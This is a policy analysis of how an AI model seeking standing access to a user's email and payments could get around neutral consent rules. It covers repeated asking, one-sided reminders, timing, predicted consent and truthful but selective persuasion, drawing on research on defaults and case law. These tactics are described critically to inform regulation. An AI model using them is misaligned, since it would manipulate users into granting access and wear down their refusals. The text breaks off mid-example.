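A cookie banner disappears once a visitor refuses, but an assistant can keep sending messages after Ruth presses "Do not allow", and those messages can undo each part of the symmetry between the accept and reject options.

If "Allow" takes effect at once, "Do not allow" has to as well, without an "Are you sure?" or a request for Ruth's reasons. If she types "no thanks" instead of pressing a button, the assistant should record that as a refusal. Withdrawing access has to be as easy as granting it. If she grants access and later writes "stop reading my email", the access should end immediately, without her having to open Settings.

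The request also combines two permissions: searching Ruth's email for charges and making payments. California forbids businesses to bundle consent for the data uses a service needs with consent for unrelated ones. An app that finds cheap petrol, for example, can't bundle permission to use a driver's location for that purpose with permission to sell it to data brokers. By the same logic, Ruth should be able to allow the email search without allowing payments. People would probably accept less often if the choices were separate. In the pop-up experiment by Nouwens and colleagues, showing more detailed options on the first page lowered acceptance by 9 to 20 percentage points.

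Finality needs the most care, because a yes gives the assistant access until Ruth withdraws it, while a no may last only until the next request. Suppose she has a 10 percent chance of agreeing each time, perhaps because she is sometimes tired or in a hurry, and each answer is independent of the others. The probability that she has agreed at least once after *n* requests is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. Over a year, that is more than 99 percent if the assistant asks every week, and 19 percent if it asks twice, as the Commission's six-month pause would allow. A refusal would last as long as an acceptance only if the assistant waited for Ruth to raise the subject herself.

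A complete ban on asking again would sometimes work against a user who has refused the assistant ongoing access to her email. If she later asks it to find every duplicate charge in her inbox, it has to explain that it needs access. It could then request permission to read her email for that task only, leaving her earlier refusal in place.

An assistant can keep pressing a user to grant access without repeating the request. It might tell a user who refused access to her inbox that it would have spotted a charge sooner with that access, which may be true. A user who granted access to her card is unlikely to hear the equivalent remark, that the assistant could not have made last week's mistaken payment without it. An auditor with the firm's logs could count how often the assistant reminds users who refused of the benefits of access, and how often it reminds users who accepted of the risks. If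 the first happens every week and the second never does, the assistant is still pressing users to change their answer only when they refused.

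## Defaults and the requirement to choose

Ruth may press neither button. If she puts her phone down halfway through the request, the default determines whether the assistant can read her email, which it can on the firm's version of the screen but not on the neutral one. Balanced wording and equal buttons make no difference if she doesn't answer, so regulators also need a rule for how to treat her silence.

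### Why people keep the default

People keep a default for three main reasons. Changing it takes effort, even if it is only a few taps. Some people never notice that they have a choice. Others take the default as advice, because they assume whoever set it knew what suits most users.

People keep defaults for different reasons, and each reason needs a different remedy. Making the setting easier to change helps people who find switching tiresome, but people who never saw the setting need a prompt that points it out. Those who read the default as advice need to know who chose it and what that party stood to gain.

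Brot-Goldberg, Layton and colleagues (2023), in *The Behavioral Foundations of Default Effects*, found strong evidence of inattention among older Americans on low incomes, whose public drug insurance has a default plan for people who don't pick one. They estimate that when the default changed from one year to the next, 96 percent of people went along with it. People were hardly more likely to switch when the new plan suited them badly, even if staying meant taking substantially less medication, so effort was not the only obstacle. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues attribute two-thirds of the variation in active choice to passing changes in the same person's attention, so the few who chose were not mainly a fixed group of careful people.

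*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) gives the best estimate of the average effect of defaults. It combined 58 sets of results, covering 73,675 people, that compared opt-in and opt-out versions of a choice. Making an option the default increased its uptake by an average of 0.68 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), or about 27 percentage points for yes/no choices. The paper also cites a meta-analysis of framing in risky choices, where the average effect was 0.31 standard deviations, less than half as large.

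The effect varied widely around the average. The default had a significant effect in the expected direction in 46 of the 58 results and no significant effect in ten. In the other two, people chose the option less often when it was the default. About 98 percent of the variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance, so the average of 27 points is a poor prediction for any particular screen.

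To explain why the effects varied, two coders rated how strongly each study's design would make people see the default as advice, as the easy option or as something they already had. Defaults had larger effects when they looked like advice or like something people already had. Ease made no detectable difference, but few of the studies varied it much. Real policies sometimes vary it more. Chile, for example, used to let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box, and later required a notarized statement.

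Jachimowicz and colleagues mention another experiment in which defaults had less influence on people who distrusted whoever had set them. Ruth may lack that protection. Her assistant has just found a wrongful charge on her card, so she has good reason to trust it and may take its default as good advice.

In four experiments, *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) found that defaults had more influence when people had to decide quickly, and little or none when they had longer. A default is therefore likely to influence someone most when they are handling a request in the middle of another task, which is when agents usually ask.

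### Treating silence as refusal

A regulator looking for a neutral default can treat silence as refusal, make everyone choose, or give each person the option they would probably prefer. European consent law treats silence as refusal.

The leading case began with a German online lottery in 2013. Its organiser, Planet49, showed entrants two checkboxes. The first was empty, and entrants had to tick it, agreeing to advertising from sponsors, to take part. The second was already ticked, which allowed Planet49 to place cookies that followed entrants' browsing on its advertising partners' websites. A German appeal court accepted the pre-ticked box, partly because users would realise that they could clear it.

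In *Planet49* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a user does not consent by leaving a pre-ticked box ticked. EU law defined consent as an "indication" of a person's wishes, and the Court read this as requiring active behaviour. It added that, in practice, nobody can tell from a box left ticked whether the user agreed to the text, skipped it or never noticed the box.

The history of the cookie rule supported this reading. EU legislators first gave users a right to refuse cookies, then in 2009 required their consent instead. The later GDPR is more explicit, since its preamble says that "silence, pre-ticked boxes or inactivity" do not amount to consent. The Court also rejected Planet49's argument that pressing the button to enter the lottery showed agreement to the cookies, because consent must relate specifically to the use in question.

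The Court's practical point explains why refusal is a sensible default even when many people would say yes. This default leaves Ruth's accounts unchanged until she does something that shows she agrees, and it doesn't require assuming that she objects.

A refusal default disadvantages people who want to grant access but don't respond. In the earlier example of 1,000 users, about 375 would prefer to grant access if frame-followers want the same things as everyone else. If nobody responded, a refusal default would leave those 375 without a service they wanted, while an access default would open the accounts of the 625 who did not want it. It is also easier to grant access late than to undo access already given.

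When the default is refusal, the asker also has a reason to try harder to get people to agree, as American banks did when they needed customers' consent to charge certain overdraft fees.

### Requiring an answer

Active choice still needs a default, although it can look more neutral than any default because the person has to pick an option. Under such a rule, Ruth could not continue using the assistant until she pressed one of the two buttons. But she could close the app without pressing either, and the firm would need to know what to do then. For a consent request, the default would have to be refusal.

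Organ donation offers a test of whether people answer differently when they have to say yes or no. Under the usual opt-in question, people who want to be donors tick a box and everyone else leaves it blank. *Kessler and Roth on organ donor registration* (The Faculty Lounge, 2025) reports that earlier research found a yes/no question raised agreement by 37 percentage points, but participants in that research were making hypothetical choices.

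California switched to a yes/no question, and Judd Kessler and Alvin Roth compared its organ donor registrations with those in 25 other states. Kessler told Connecticut Public (2015) that fewer people signed up when they had to say yes or no. The yes/no question also didn't increase registrations in the two economists' Massachusetts experiment, where participants could change their real donor status. An early version of the experiment had only 368 participants, nearly half of them full-time students, as Bend Bulletin's *Ask often to get more organ donors* reports. But Kessler and Roth (2025) reached the same conclusion in *Increasing Organ Donor Registration as a Means to Increase Transplantation*, using new registration data from American states.

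This was disappointing for anyone who hoped that active choice would produce more donors. It is less of a problem for a neutral presentation rule, which has no target for how many people agree. The gap between hypothetical and real results is a bigger concern, because much of the research on consent screens also relies on imagined decisions.

When people are required to answer, a "no" can also count for more than a box left blank. Kessler and Roth, in *Don't Take No for an Answer*, found that people were more willing to support donating a dead person's organs if that person had never opted in than if the person had answered "no". This is a drawback of requiring an answer about organ donation, but it could help Ruth, since a recorded refusal gives her a stronger claim that the assistant should stop asking. If she ignored the request, the firm could argue that she hadn't seen it.

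Under active choice, Ruth may press any button to get back to her task, as people often do with cookie banners. A refusal default protects users who ignore a request, and active choice removes that protection.

### Browser choice screens in Europe

The EU has tried active choice on a much larger scale. Since March 2024, its Digital Markets Act has required Apple and Google to show phone users a screen where they choose a browser, instead of giving them Safari or Chrome by default.

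Akesson, Amlani and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage*, measured how this affected use of Firefox, Mozilla's browser. They compared the change in Firefox use after March 2024 in the 27 EU countries with the change over the same weeks in 43 countries outside the EU, where the mandate did not apply. They used this method, called difference-in-differences, because other things might have changed over the same period.

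Suppose daily users rise from 100 to 150 in the EU but fall from 100 to 90 elsewhere. If the EU would have followed the same trend without the screens, it would also have ended at 90. The estimated effect is then 150/90, an increase of 67 percent. The real estimates below use data from 2022 to 2025.

| Estimated increase in Firefox use | iOS | Android |
|---|---|---|
| First month | 12 percent | None detectable |
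| Average over the whole period after the mandate | 60 percent | 6 percent |
| From month 15 onward | 113 percent | 12 percent |

The two systems probably differ mainly because far more Apple users saw a choice screen. Apple showed it to existing users when they opened Safari, and again after a later update if Safari was still their default. Google showed it mainly on new phones, and only where Chrome was the default.

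Akesson and colleagues roughly estimate how much this matters. In an industry survey, 36 percent of smartphone users planned to buy their next phone within a year. If only that share of Android users saw the screen, a 12 percent rise overall implies a rise of about 33 percent (12/0.36) among those who did. Samsung phones account for about 51 percent of Android use in the EU, and some have a default browser other than Chrome. If no Samsung phone showed the screen, the rise among those who saw it would be about 68 percent (12/(0.36 × 0.49)).

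The companies also treated the user's choice differently. In later versions of iOS, a browser that someone downloads through the screen replaces Safari in the row of icons at the bottom of the phone. On most Android phones, Chrome keeps its place there even after the user picks another browser. Apple also removed a "Not Now" button that had let people skip the question and keep Safari. Because the number of people who saw a screen also differed, the study can't separate its effect from the effects of these details.

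The data cover only Firefox, so they don't show which browsers lost users or whether people were happier with what they chose. Mozilla, which has an interest in the result, supplied the data, employs two of the seven authors and funded an earlier project by four of the others. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

### What the design of the screen changes

That earlier project was a 2023 experiment on the design of the screens. In *Can browser choice screens be effective?*, Akesson, Luca and colleagues asked 12,000 people in Germany, Spain and Poland to set up a simulated Android phone or Windows computer. Some people got a pre-set browser, and the rest saw one of four choice screens.

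The order of the browsers mattered even though each person made only one choice. Chrome's share fell by 7 percentage points when it moved from first to fourth place. The same move reduced the share of the pre-set browsers, Samsung Internet and Microsoft Edge, by 6 points, a 38 percent drop in their support. More information had a smaller effect. When the screen included descriptions, star ratings and an explanation of what a browser is, the share of people who chose Chrome or one of the pre-set browsers fell from 73 to 70 percent.

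Timing had a large effect on how many people chose the pre-set browser. Among people who saw the screen while setting up the device, 11 percent chose it, compared with 19 percent of those who saw the same screen after clicking on the browser's icon. A rule about the screen's wording, order and buttons would not have prevented this difference. Ruth's assistant may likewise gain from choosing when to ask.

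These people were using a simulated device in a paid study, so they may have paid more attention than someone setting up a new phone. *Competition by Design*, by Kandula, Cohney and Mayer, describes an experiment that changes the default search engine on participants' own iPhones and computers, then examines their search histories. Its 15 groups include people who choose from a list of five engines, people who see the same list with Google last, and people whose phones switch to DuckDuckGo without a choice. The researchers check again after a delay to see whether any changes last. The paper reports no results, but comparing these groups should help separate the effect of asking people to choose from the effects of list order and of the default itself.

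### The case against choice screens

*The Magical Number 2 (Minus Two)* (Vasquez Duque, 2025) argues that choice screens have barely changed which products people use. Microsoft's 2010 browser ballot, which had a faulty shuffle, lowered Internet Explorer's market share by about two percentage points. A later choice screen on Android phones reduced Google's search share by less than one point. Vasquez Duque estimates that the Digital Markets Act reduced Chrome's share by 1.8 points and Google's share of searches by 0.56.

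Google lost more than ten points in Russia and Turkey, but both governments restricted its agreements with phone makers. Russia ended Google's exclusive contracts as well as asking people to choose. Turkey had no choice screen, but it stopped Google from requiring phone makers to set its search engine as the default, and Huawei switched to a rival, Yandex. Vasquez Duque concludes that changing a default has far more effect than giving people a choice, and that most people shown a choice screen keep Google because they like it.

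These figures are consistent with the large increase for Firefox. If 1 percent of iPhone users had Firefox, growth of 113 percent would bring that to only 2.1 percent. Market shares also cover all users, including Android users who never saw a screen, and Vasquez Duque's data stop in early 2025, before the effect on Firefox peaked. The screens could have changed the behaviour of a substantial minority of those who saw them and still left Chrome dominant.

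A small change in market share is a weaker objection to a neutral presentation rule than to a competition policy. The rule has worked if people see a fair screen and choose what they already had, though their choice may reflect habit or a mistaken belief about the alternatives. Hunt Allcott and colleagues tested this with 2,354 American desktop users in an experiment they describe in ProMarket. Requiring Google users to choose a search engine raised Bing's share by only 1.1 percentage points. Yet people had overestimated how much better Google was, and a third of those who accepted payment to try Bing for two weeks wanted to keep it.

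Ruth knows even less about standing access than those users knew about Bing, so if she were forced to answer, she would mostly be guessing. A trial might teach her more. But if access continued after the trial unless she cancelled it, she might keep it through inattention. Allcott and colleagues also found inattention among users whose default they switched to Bing, many of whom did not switch back.

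### A default that follows the person's preference

The remaining option is to make each person's default what they would probably have chosen. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues' results support this for drug insurance. If people stay in their default plan however badly it fits, a default that covers their medicines will help them more than a reminder to choose. They have to be in some plan, and their prescriptions are a fair guide to which one suits them.

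An AI firm could make a similar argument, since its assistant has read Ruth's messages for months and might predict her answer well. Suppose its predictions are right for 90 percent of the 1,000 users, equally often for those who want it to have access and those who don't. If it acted on the predictions whenever people failed to respond, about 63 of the 625 users who don't want it to have access could lose control of their email without having done anything.

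The firm would also have an incentive to predict "yes", because it earns more from that prediction and nobody outside the firm could easily check a prediction about someone who never answered. Even an accurate prediction would fail the *Planet49* test, since it involves no action by Ruth. Regulators could more safely let the assistant use predictions to withhold requests that the user would probably refuse.

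### Defaults behind the yes

Under a refusal default, Ruth gives no permission if she does nothing. If she presses "Allow", the firm may still decide how long the permission lasts, how much it covers and how she can withdraw it. These settings are second-level defaults because they take effect only after someone has agreed.

Planet49 used a default after an active choice. The text beside its empty checkbox linked to a list of 57 companies, each with an "Unsubscribe" link. Entrants had to tick the box themselves, but if they didn't unsubscribe from enough companies, Planet49 would choose up to 30 advertisers for them. The Court of Justice did not rule on this arrangement because the German court had asked only about the pre-ticked box.

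Workplace pensions show the same pattern. Research reviewed by Akesson and colleagues found that automatic enrolment led many more American employees to save for retirement, and that many of them then kept the default contribution rate and investments.

Ruth's neutral request has this weakness too. It says she can withdraw access at any time, but choosing "Allow" still gives permission with no end date, for her whole inbox and for payments of any size.

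| What her "Allow" leaves open | Setting that suits the firm | Narrower setting |
|---|---|---|
| How long | Until Ruth withdraws access | Until this search for charges is finished |
| How widely | Her whole inbox and any payment | Messages about purchases, and no payments |
| How revocably | A page in Settings, and the firm keeps its copies of her email | Writing "stop" in the chat ends access and deletes the copies |

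The effect could be large. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 users press "Allow" on a perfectly balanced screen. If access ends after one task unless they extend it, perhaps 40 percent, or 120 people, make it permanent. If access is permanent unless they shorten it, and the default has the average effect that Jachimowicz and colleagues found, 67 percent, or about 201 people, leave it permanent. Around 81 people would have given the assistant permanent access because of a setting they saw only after agreeing, or never saw.

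*Planet49* deals with part of this by requiring websites to tell users how long cookies will operate and whether third parties can have access to them. The Court set no limit on the period, so a firm could choose a long one as long as it said so. The requirement that consent be specific may help more. If the firm later gives its assistant the ability to open bank accounts, Ruth's old permission to make payments should not cover opening them.

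A regulator could apply the refusal default at every level, so that the assistant gets the narrowest access that will do the job and needs further approval for anything more. Users would then face more requests, which may tire them into agreeing, and the assistant could make its case again each time a permission expired. To limit the number of requests, the regulator could let permission to read certain messages last for several months but require separate approval for each payment, because a mistaken payment is harder to undo.

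## What happened when human askers kept the conversation

Banks, app publishers, medical researchers and police officers have all had to ask people questions under rules that covered the question but not the conversation around it. Their experience shows how an asker's influence can move from a regulated feature of the presentation to an unregulated one, a shift called displacement.

### Overdraft fees at American banks

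If an American with $3 in her bank account buys a $5 coffee with a debit card, she may end up with a very expensive loan. The bank can decline the payment, which costs her nothing, or it can pay the shop and charge her an overdraft fee. In 2014, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) found that the median fee was $34. Most debit card overdraft fees were for purchases of $24 or less, and most customers repaid the money within three days.

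Until 2010, many banks enrolled their customers in overdraft coverage automatically. The Federal Reserve then made refusal the default for cash withdrawals and one-off debit card purchases. Before charging an overdraft fee on these transactions, a bank has to give the customer a notice that closely follows a model form, and the customer has to opt in. The bank can't add a sales message to the notice or offer a worse account to customers who refuse.

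The rules for the overdraft notice did not stop banks from making their case outside it. In *When Nudges Fail* (2013), the law professor Lauren Willis shows how banks could undo each reason people keep a default. A bank could make opting in as easy as pressing a button at a cash machine, keep reminding customers who hadn't opted in, and have its clerks recommend it. Existing customers were used to having their overdrafts paid, so a bank could warn them that they were about to lose that coverage.

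Many who opted in had misunderstood the choice. The Center for Responsible Lending, a consumer group that campaigns against these fees, surveyed bank customers in 2011. Among those who had opted in, 60 percent said an important reason was to avoid a fee if the bank declined their card, although banks charge no such fee. Sixty-four percent said they opted in to avoid bouncing paper cheques, which the rule doesn't cover. The model form says the bank may decline a payment, but not that a declined payment is free.

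The CFPB reported in 2013 that less than 10 percent of new customers opted in at some of the banks it studied, and more than 40 percent did at others. The banks' customers differed, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of sales talk alone. But the form can't explain the gap, because every bank had to use nearly the same one.

Willis also worried that the people who leave a protective default may be those who need it most. The CFPB's 2014 figures are consistent with this. Customers who had opted in paid about $22 a month on average in overdraft and bounced-payment fees, and the rest paid about $3. Opting in exposes people to more fees, but people who often run short of money may also be more likely to opt in.

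The CFPB's lawsuit against TCF National Bank, filed in January 2017, shows what a determined bank might do, although much of this is alleged. According to the complaint, staff opening new accounts took customers through several terms they had to accept, then presented the overdraft notice the same way, so that it looked mandatory too. Staff allegedly asked existing customers whether they wanted their cards to keep working as before, and treated a yes as consent to the fees. The agency also claimed that managers could earn bonuses for high opt-in rates, and that about 66 percent of TCF's customers had opted in by 2014, more than three times the rate at other banks.

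In September 2017, a federal judge dismissed the claim that TCF had broken the opt-in rule, but let the agency pursue its claims of deceptive and abusive conduct. TCF settled before trial in July 2018 without admitting wrongdoing, and agreed to return $25 million to customers and pay a $5 million penalty.

So a bank can satisfy a rule about the form and still have to answer for what its staff say when presenting it. But customers then depend on the general law against deception, which is slow and does little about sales talk that is true but one-sided. TCF's customers had to wait eight years after the opt-in rule took effect.

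### Apple's tracking prompt

Since April 2021, iPhone apps have needed the user's permission to read the phone's advertising identifier, a code that lets different companies recognise the same device. Apple wrote the request, which it calls App Tracking Transparency (ATT). The original version asked whether the app could "track" the user across other companies' apps and websites, and the publisher could add only a sentence or two of explanation. If the user does nothing, the app gets a string of zeros instead of the identifier.

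Publishers still controlled the screens before the prompt. Because Apple gave them so little space in the prompt itself, some first showed a "pre-prompt" of their own to explain why they wanted permission. Apple's design guidelines forbid these screens from offering a reward for agreeing, imitating the real prompt or drawing attention to its "Allow" button. Within those limits, publishers can choose what to argue and when to show the screen.

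Most users refused anyway. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining App Tracking Transparency*, credits the prompt with cutting the share of American iPhone and iPad users whom advertisers could track from 72.6 to 17.9 percent. Reports soon after the launch put the share who agreed at 11 to 15 percent, according to PPC Land (2026), while the analytics company Adjust gave an average of 38 percent for early 2026. These figures come from different sources and may cover different apps, so the increase doesn't show that publishers became more persuasive. Measuring the effect of a pre-prompt would require comparing similar users who did and did not see one.

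The prompt was neutral in that the asker had not written it. But Apple also sells advertising, and it wrote a friendlier request for its own ads. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, said in February 2025 that this difference "may amount to unequal treatment and self-preferencing". In its preliminary view, the prompt for other companies' apps steered users toward refusing, and Apple's own steered them toward accepting. The authority pointed to a hand-shaped warning symbol, the word "tracking", unclear descriptions of how companies would use the data, the unequal space for explaining the benefits, and the order of the buttons. The table compares the two requests with the one that has since replaced the prompt for other companies' apps.

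| | Old prompt for other companies' apps | Apple's prompt for its own advertising | New prompt for other companies' apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it calls the practice | "Track your activity" | "Personalised ads" | "Link your app activity" with other companies' data |
| Buttons | "Ask App Not to Track", with "Allow" below | "Turn On Personalised Ads", with "Turn Off" below | "Allow" and "Reject" |
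| Space for the case in favour | One or two sentences | Apple's own explanation that ads may become more relevant | Up to 4,000 characters |

The technology blog Pixel Envy found the order of the buttons especially damning. *After Regulator’s Investigation, Apple Will Make Changes to App Tracking Transparency Prompts* argues that, whichever position is better, Apple had no innocent reason to put refusal at the top of one prompt and at the bottom of the other.

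Apple argues that the two practices differ. It uses "tracking" to mean combining data from different companies, and its own advertising uses data from its own services. Apple also told Reuters that the old prompt was clear and effective and that German data protection authorities agreed (Cyprus Mail, *Apple to change app data consent rules, German regulator says*, 2026). Those authorities did view the system favourably, but did not think data protection law required it.

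The German authority never reached a final decision on whether Apple had broken the law. Apple rejected the authority's assessment but offered to change the prompt. In August 2026 the authority made Apple's commitments binding for seven years and closed the case without a fine. ZAW (2026), a German advertising industry association, nevertheless describes the outcome as a competition-law finding that gives companies a basis for claiming damages. Its members would benefit if courts agreed.

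In March 2025, France's Autorité de la concurrence (2025) fined Apple €150 million after complaints from associations of advertisers, media buyers and online publishers, and Italy fined it €98.6 million that December. Both cases concerned the burden of asking users twice, because publishers often needed one consent under data protection law and another under Apple's rules. Between the two fines, Apple warned that "intense lobbying" might force it to withdraw its tracking prompt from Europe (MacRumors, *Apple Warns App Tracking Transparency Could Be Disabled in Europe*, 2025).

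Apple instead released the new prompt with iOS 27.2 on 26 October 2026. *iOS 27.2 and iPadOS 27.2* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a summary of the update that lists the prompt among its changes for the European Union. According to *5 EU countries lose Apple's standard tracking prompt for a redesigned one* (Rijo, 2026), apps in Germany, France, Italy, Poland and Romania may use only this version of the prompt, and publishers elsewhere in the EU can choose it.

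Apple's part of the text no longer contains the warning symbol or the word "tracking", and the refusal button is now clearly worded as a refusal. These changes make the options more symmetric. But the publisher can now write up to 4,000 characters about the advantages of personalised advertising, with bold type and bullet points, on the same screen as the buttons. That limit is nearly twenty times the length of the text in Ruth's neutral request. An optional button opens a further page of information.

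The authority's president, Andreas Mundt, said that it was "expressly not our aim to help achieve the highest possible levels of consent", and that users should be equally free to refuse. Moving the argument from a pre-prompt into the prompt does help users, because Apple's own text appears beside it and discloses that the app may share their information with data brokers. But the publisher has no duty to include the case against consenting in its 4,000 characters.

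Competition law may explain why the remedy took this form. The complaint was that Apple treated two groups of advertisers differently. Apple could have removed that difference by adding a warning hand to its own prompt, so that both requests nudged users toward refusal. The commitments instead removed the discouraging features from the publishers' request, which treats the companies more equally but doesn't necessarily leave users better informed.

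The commitments also cover repeated requests. A publisher that links its own consent screen to Apple's prompt may not show the prompt to a German user who has already refused the same use of data on that screen. But apps throughout the EU may now ask again a year after the last answer, unless the user has turned off all such requests. Rijo (2026), in *Apple's German ATT deal lets apps re-ask users who already said no*, points out that this includes people who refused under the old prompt. Apps may also ask people who agreed again, but publishers have little reason to do so. If Ruth's 10 percent chance of agreeing to each request applied here, asking once a year for seven years would give the app a 52 percent chance of getting at least one yes.

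A Polish decision of 19 October 2026, described in Centrum.cz's *Apple dostal podmínku*, requires Apple to send the country's competition authority monthly figures on how many people accept and refuse each type of prompt, before and after the change. The figures should show whether acceptance rises, but not how much of any rise comes from the publishers' arguments, because the symbol, vocabulary and buttons changed at the same time. To isolate that effect, Apple would have to show similar users the new prompt with and without the publisher's text.

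### Recruiting for a prostate cancer trial

Recruiters for the ProtecT trial also needed people to say yes, though no sales revenue depended on it. In 1999, British researchers began inviting men with early prostate cancer to join a comparison of surgery, radiotherapy and monitoring. For the comparison to be fair, chance had to decide each man's treatment. The trial's design fixed the three options and the request that he accept one at random, but he could refuse and choose a treatment himself. Recruiters explained all this in an appointment, largely in their own words.

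At first, only 30 to 40 percent of the men agreed. Donovan, Mills and colleagues recorded the appointments and interviewed patients to find out why (*Improving design and conduct of randomised trials by embedding them in qualitative research*, 2002). Recruiters had been presenting surgery and radiotherapy first, as aggressive treatments that might cure the cancer, and monitoring last. Some patients took its name, "watchful waiting", to mean that doctors would watch them die. The word "trial" also caused trouble, because it suggested that doctors would try something and see what happened.

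The researchers asked recruiters to start with monitoring and to give the three treatments equal weight. Recruiters said "active monitoring" instead of "watchful waiting", explained its regular tests more clearly, and called the "trial" a "study". They stressed that most men with the disease would be alive ten years later, and explained with more conviction that nobody knew which treatment was best. Agreement rose to about 70 percent.

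The increase was large given that the question stayed the same, but it came from a comparison over time, and the team changed several things at once. Some of the changes also gave patients new information, so framing can't account for the whole increase. Who did the recruiting seems to have mattered less. In a separate experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 150 men to discuss the trial with a nurse or a surgeon. With a nurse, 67 percent agreed to have their treatment chosen at random, compared with 71 percent with a surgeon, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

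The early appointments had favoured surgery and radiotherapy, so the new approach arguably made the conversation more neutral. The trial's results support what the recruiters told patients about survival, and a man who had refused because he thought monitoring meant certain death would have been wrong. After 15 years, about 3 percent of the men had died of prostate cancer, with no significant difference between the three groups, though the disease had spread more often among those assigned to monitoring.

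But the researchers judged their changes largely by how many men agreed. Another team could use recordings and interviews in the same way to learn why patients refuse to join a badly designed trial, then adjust the conversation until more accept. To tell whether the changes informed patients better or just persuaded more of them, researchers would also have to test patients' understanding of what they were agreeing to, including the drawbacks.

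### The officer beside the line-up

In a photo line-up, the police show a witness a picture of their suspect among pictures of people they know to be innocent, and ask whether any of them is the culprit. Malpass and Devine (1981) found in *Eyewitness Identification* that the instructions strongly affect the witness's answer. They staged an act of vandalism in front of students and later showed some of them a line-up that did not include the vandal. Among these students, 78 percent of those whose instructions implied that the vandal was present picked an innocent person, compared with 33 percent of those told that he might be absent.

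A police force can therefore prevent many mistakes by making every officer read out the same fair instructions. But an officer who knows which picture shows the suspect can still influence the witness afterwards. Suppose the suspect is number four. If the witness hesitates over number two, the officer tells her to take her time and look at all the pictures. If she hesitates over number four, he asks what she remembers about that man. Each remark sounds reasonable, and the officer may not realise he is treating the two pictures differently.

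*Instruction Bias and Lineup Presentation Moderate the Effects of Administrator Knowledge on Eyewitness Identification* (Greathouse and Kovera, 2009) used a staged theft to test whether it matters if the person running a line-up knows who the suspect is. A witness's choice of the suspect was about twice as strong a sign of guilt when the administrator did not know. The administrator's knowledge had the most effect when the instructions were biased and the witness saw all the pictures at once, so fair instructions help protect witnesses from the administrator's cues as well as from biased wording. But an officer who has read a fair script can still pause, glance at a picture or ask an extra question.

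The remedy is blind administration, in which an officer who doesn't know the suspect's identity runs the line-up. This officer may want to solve the case just as much and can still talk to the witness, but doesn't know which answer to encourage. If a small police station has nobody suitable, an officer who knows who the suspect is can put each picture in a separate folder, shuffle the folders and hand them over, so that he can't tell which picture the witness is looking at. In *Identifying the Culprit* (2014), a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences recommended both blind administration and standard instructions.

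Influence can also come after the answer. Wells and Bradfield (1998), in *"Good, You Identified the Suspect"*, showed people a security video and then photographs that did not include the gunman. All 352 witnesses picked the wrong man. Those who were then told they had identified the suspect remembered being more certain of their choice, and having a better view of the gunman, than those who were told nothing. Because a jury may give such confidence a lot of weight, the committee also wanted police to record how sure a witness is before anyone comments on the choice.

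Blinding works here because a colleague can hide from the officer the fact that makes one answer more attractive. It would do little for overdraft customers, since a bank clerk always knows that "yes" brings in the fees. Similarly, a separate program could hide from Ruth's assistant which button will come first, but that wouldn't hide the fact that its firm gains when she presses "Allow".

### The conditions for displacement

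Willis concludes that a legal default is unlikely to hold when firms have a motive to oppose it and access to the people it protects, and when those people find the decision confusing and have no settled preference. ProtecT and the line-ups suggest that an asker may have two more advantages, the freedom to adapt what it says to the person's replies and better information than the person has.

| Asker | Motive | Access | Freedom to adapt | Better information |
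|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Fees | Branches, letters, phone calls and cash machines | Staff can answer each objection | How the fees work and what a refusal costs |
| App publisher | Advertising revenue | Its own screens | It can test different pre-prompts | What it does with the data |
| Trial recruiter | Enough participants | A long appointment | The recruiter hears each patient's worries | What each treatment involves |
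| Police officer | Solving the case | Presence during the line-up | The officer reacts to each hesitation | Which picture shows the suspect |
| Ruth's assistant | Revenue from standing access | The whole conversation | It writes every message for her | What the access allows, and much about Ruth herself |

Some conditions matter more than others. An asker needs both a motive and access to work around the rule. The freedom to adapt seems to strengthen displacement without being essential to it, because a bank could send the same alarming letter to every customer. The importance of the asker's better information depends on the case. An officer who doesn't know which person is the suspect can't steer the witness toward him. A bank could still press customers to opt in even if they understood the fees perfectly, though it would probably persuade fewer of them.

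The United States adopted a similar refusal default for credit cards at almost the same time. From February 2010, card companies could charge a fee for letting customers exceed their credit limit only if the customers had opted in, and regulators again supplied a model consent form. Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues (2015), in *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, studied data on 160 million card accounts and found that these fees fell almost to zero. Most card companies stopped charging them instead of campaigning for customers' consent.

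Many of these companies belonged to the same banks that were urging customers to accept overdraft fees. They knew more than their cardholders did and could have written to them just as often. But new rules also capped the fee at the amount by which a customer exceeded her limit, so going $10 over could lead to a fee of at most $10, and a company that approved the purchase could still earn interest on it. Persuading people to opt in was therefore hardly worth the cost. This fits the idea that displacement needs a motive. However, the cap would have reduced the companies' revenue under any default, so we can't tell from the fall how much the consent rule achieved alone.

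Apple's original prompt is harder to explain. Publishers had a strong motive, their own screens and a good knowledge of how they used the data, yet most users still refused. Users may have needed the publisher's explanation less than a bank customer needs the clerk's, since they could object to "tracking" without understanding the advertising market. The prompt also favored refusal and made it easy, while Apple's guidelines restricted what publishers could put on the screen before it. A form can therefore keep much of its effect even when a motivated asker speaks first, particularly if people already dislike what they are being asked to accept.

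## What a persuasive AI can still do before a neutral question

Suppose a regulator has fixed the wording of the request Ruth sees, the order of its options, its buttons and its default. The assistant still decides what to look into beforehand and what to tell her about it. Economic theory shows that these choices can be enough to get a yes from someone who reasons perfectly, even if the assistant never lies.

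### A truthful prosecutor and a rational judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and considers a wrongful conviction as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50 percent. Before any investigation, both believe the probability is 30 percent.

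The prosecutor chooses the investigation, including whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness. The law requires him to report the full result. The judge knows what he wants and which investigation he chose, and she revises her belief using Bayes's rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence.

If there is no investigation, she acquits everyone. A perfect investigation would lead her to convict the guilty 30 percent. The prosecutor can do better with one that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates an innocent person three times out of seven. Among 100 defendants:

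- 30 are guilty, and the evidence incriminates all of them.
- 70 are innocent, and the evidence incriminates 70 × 3/7 = 30 of them and clears the other 40.
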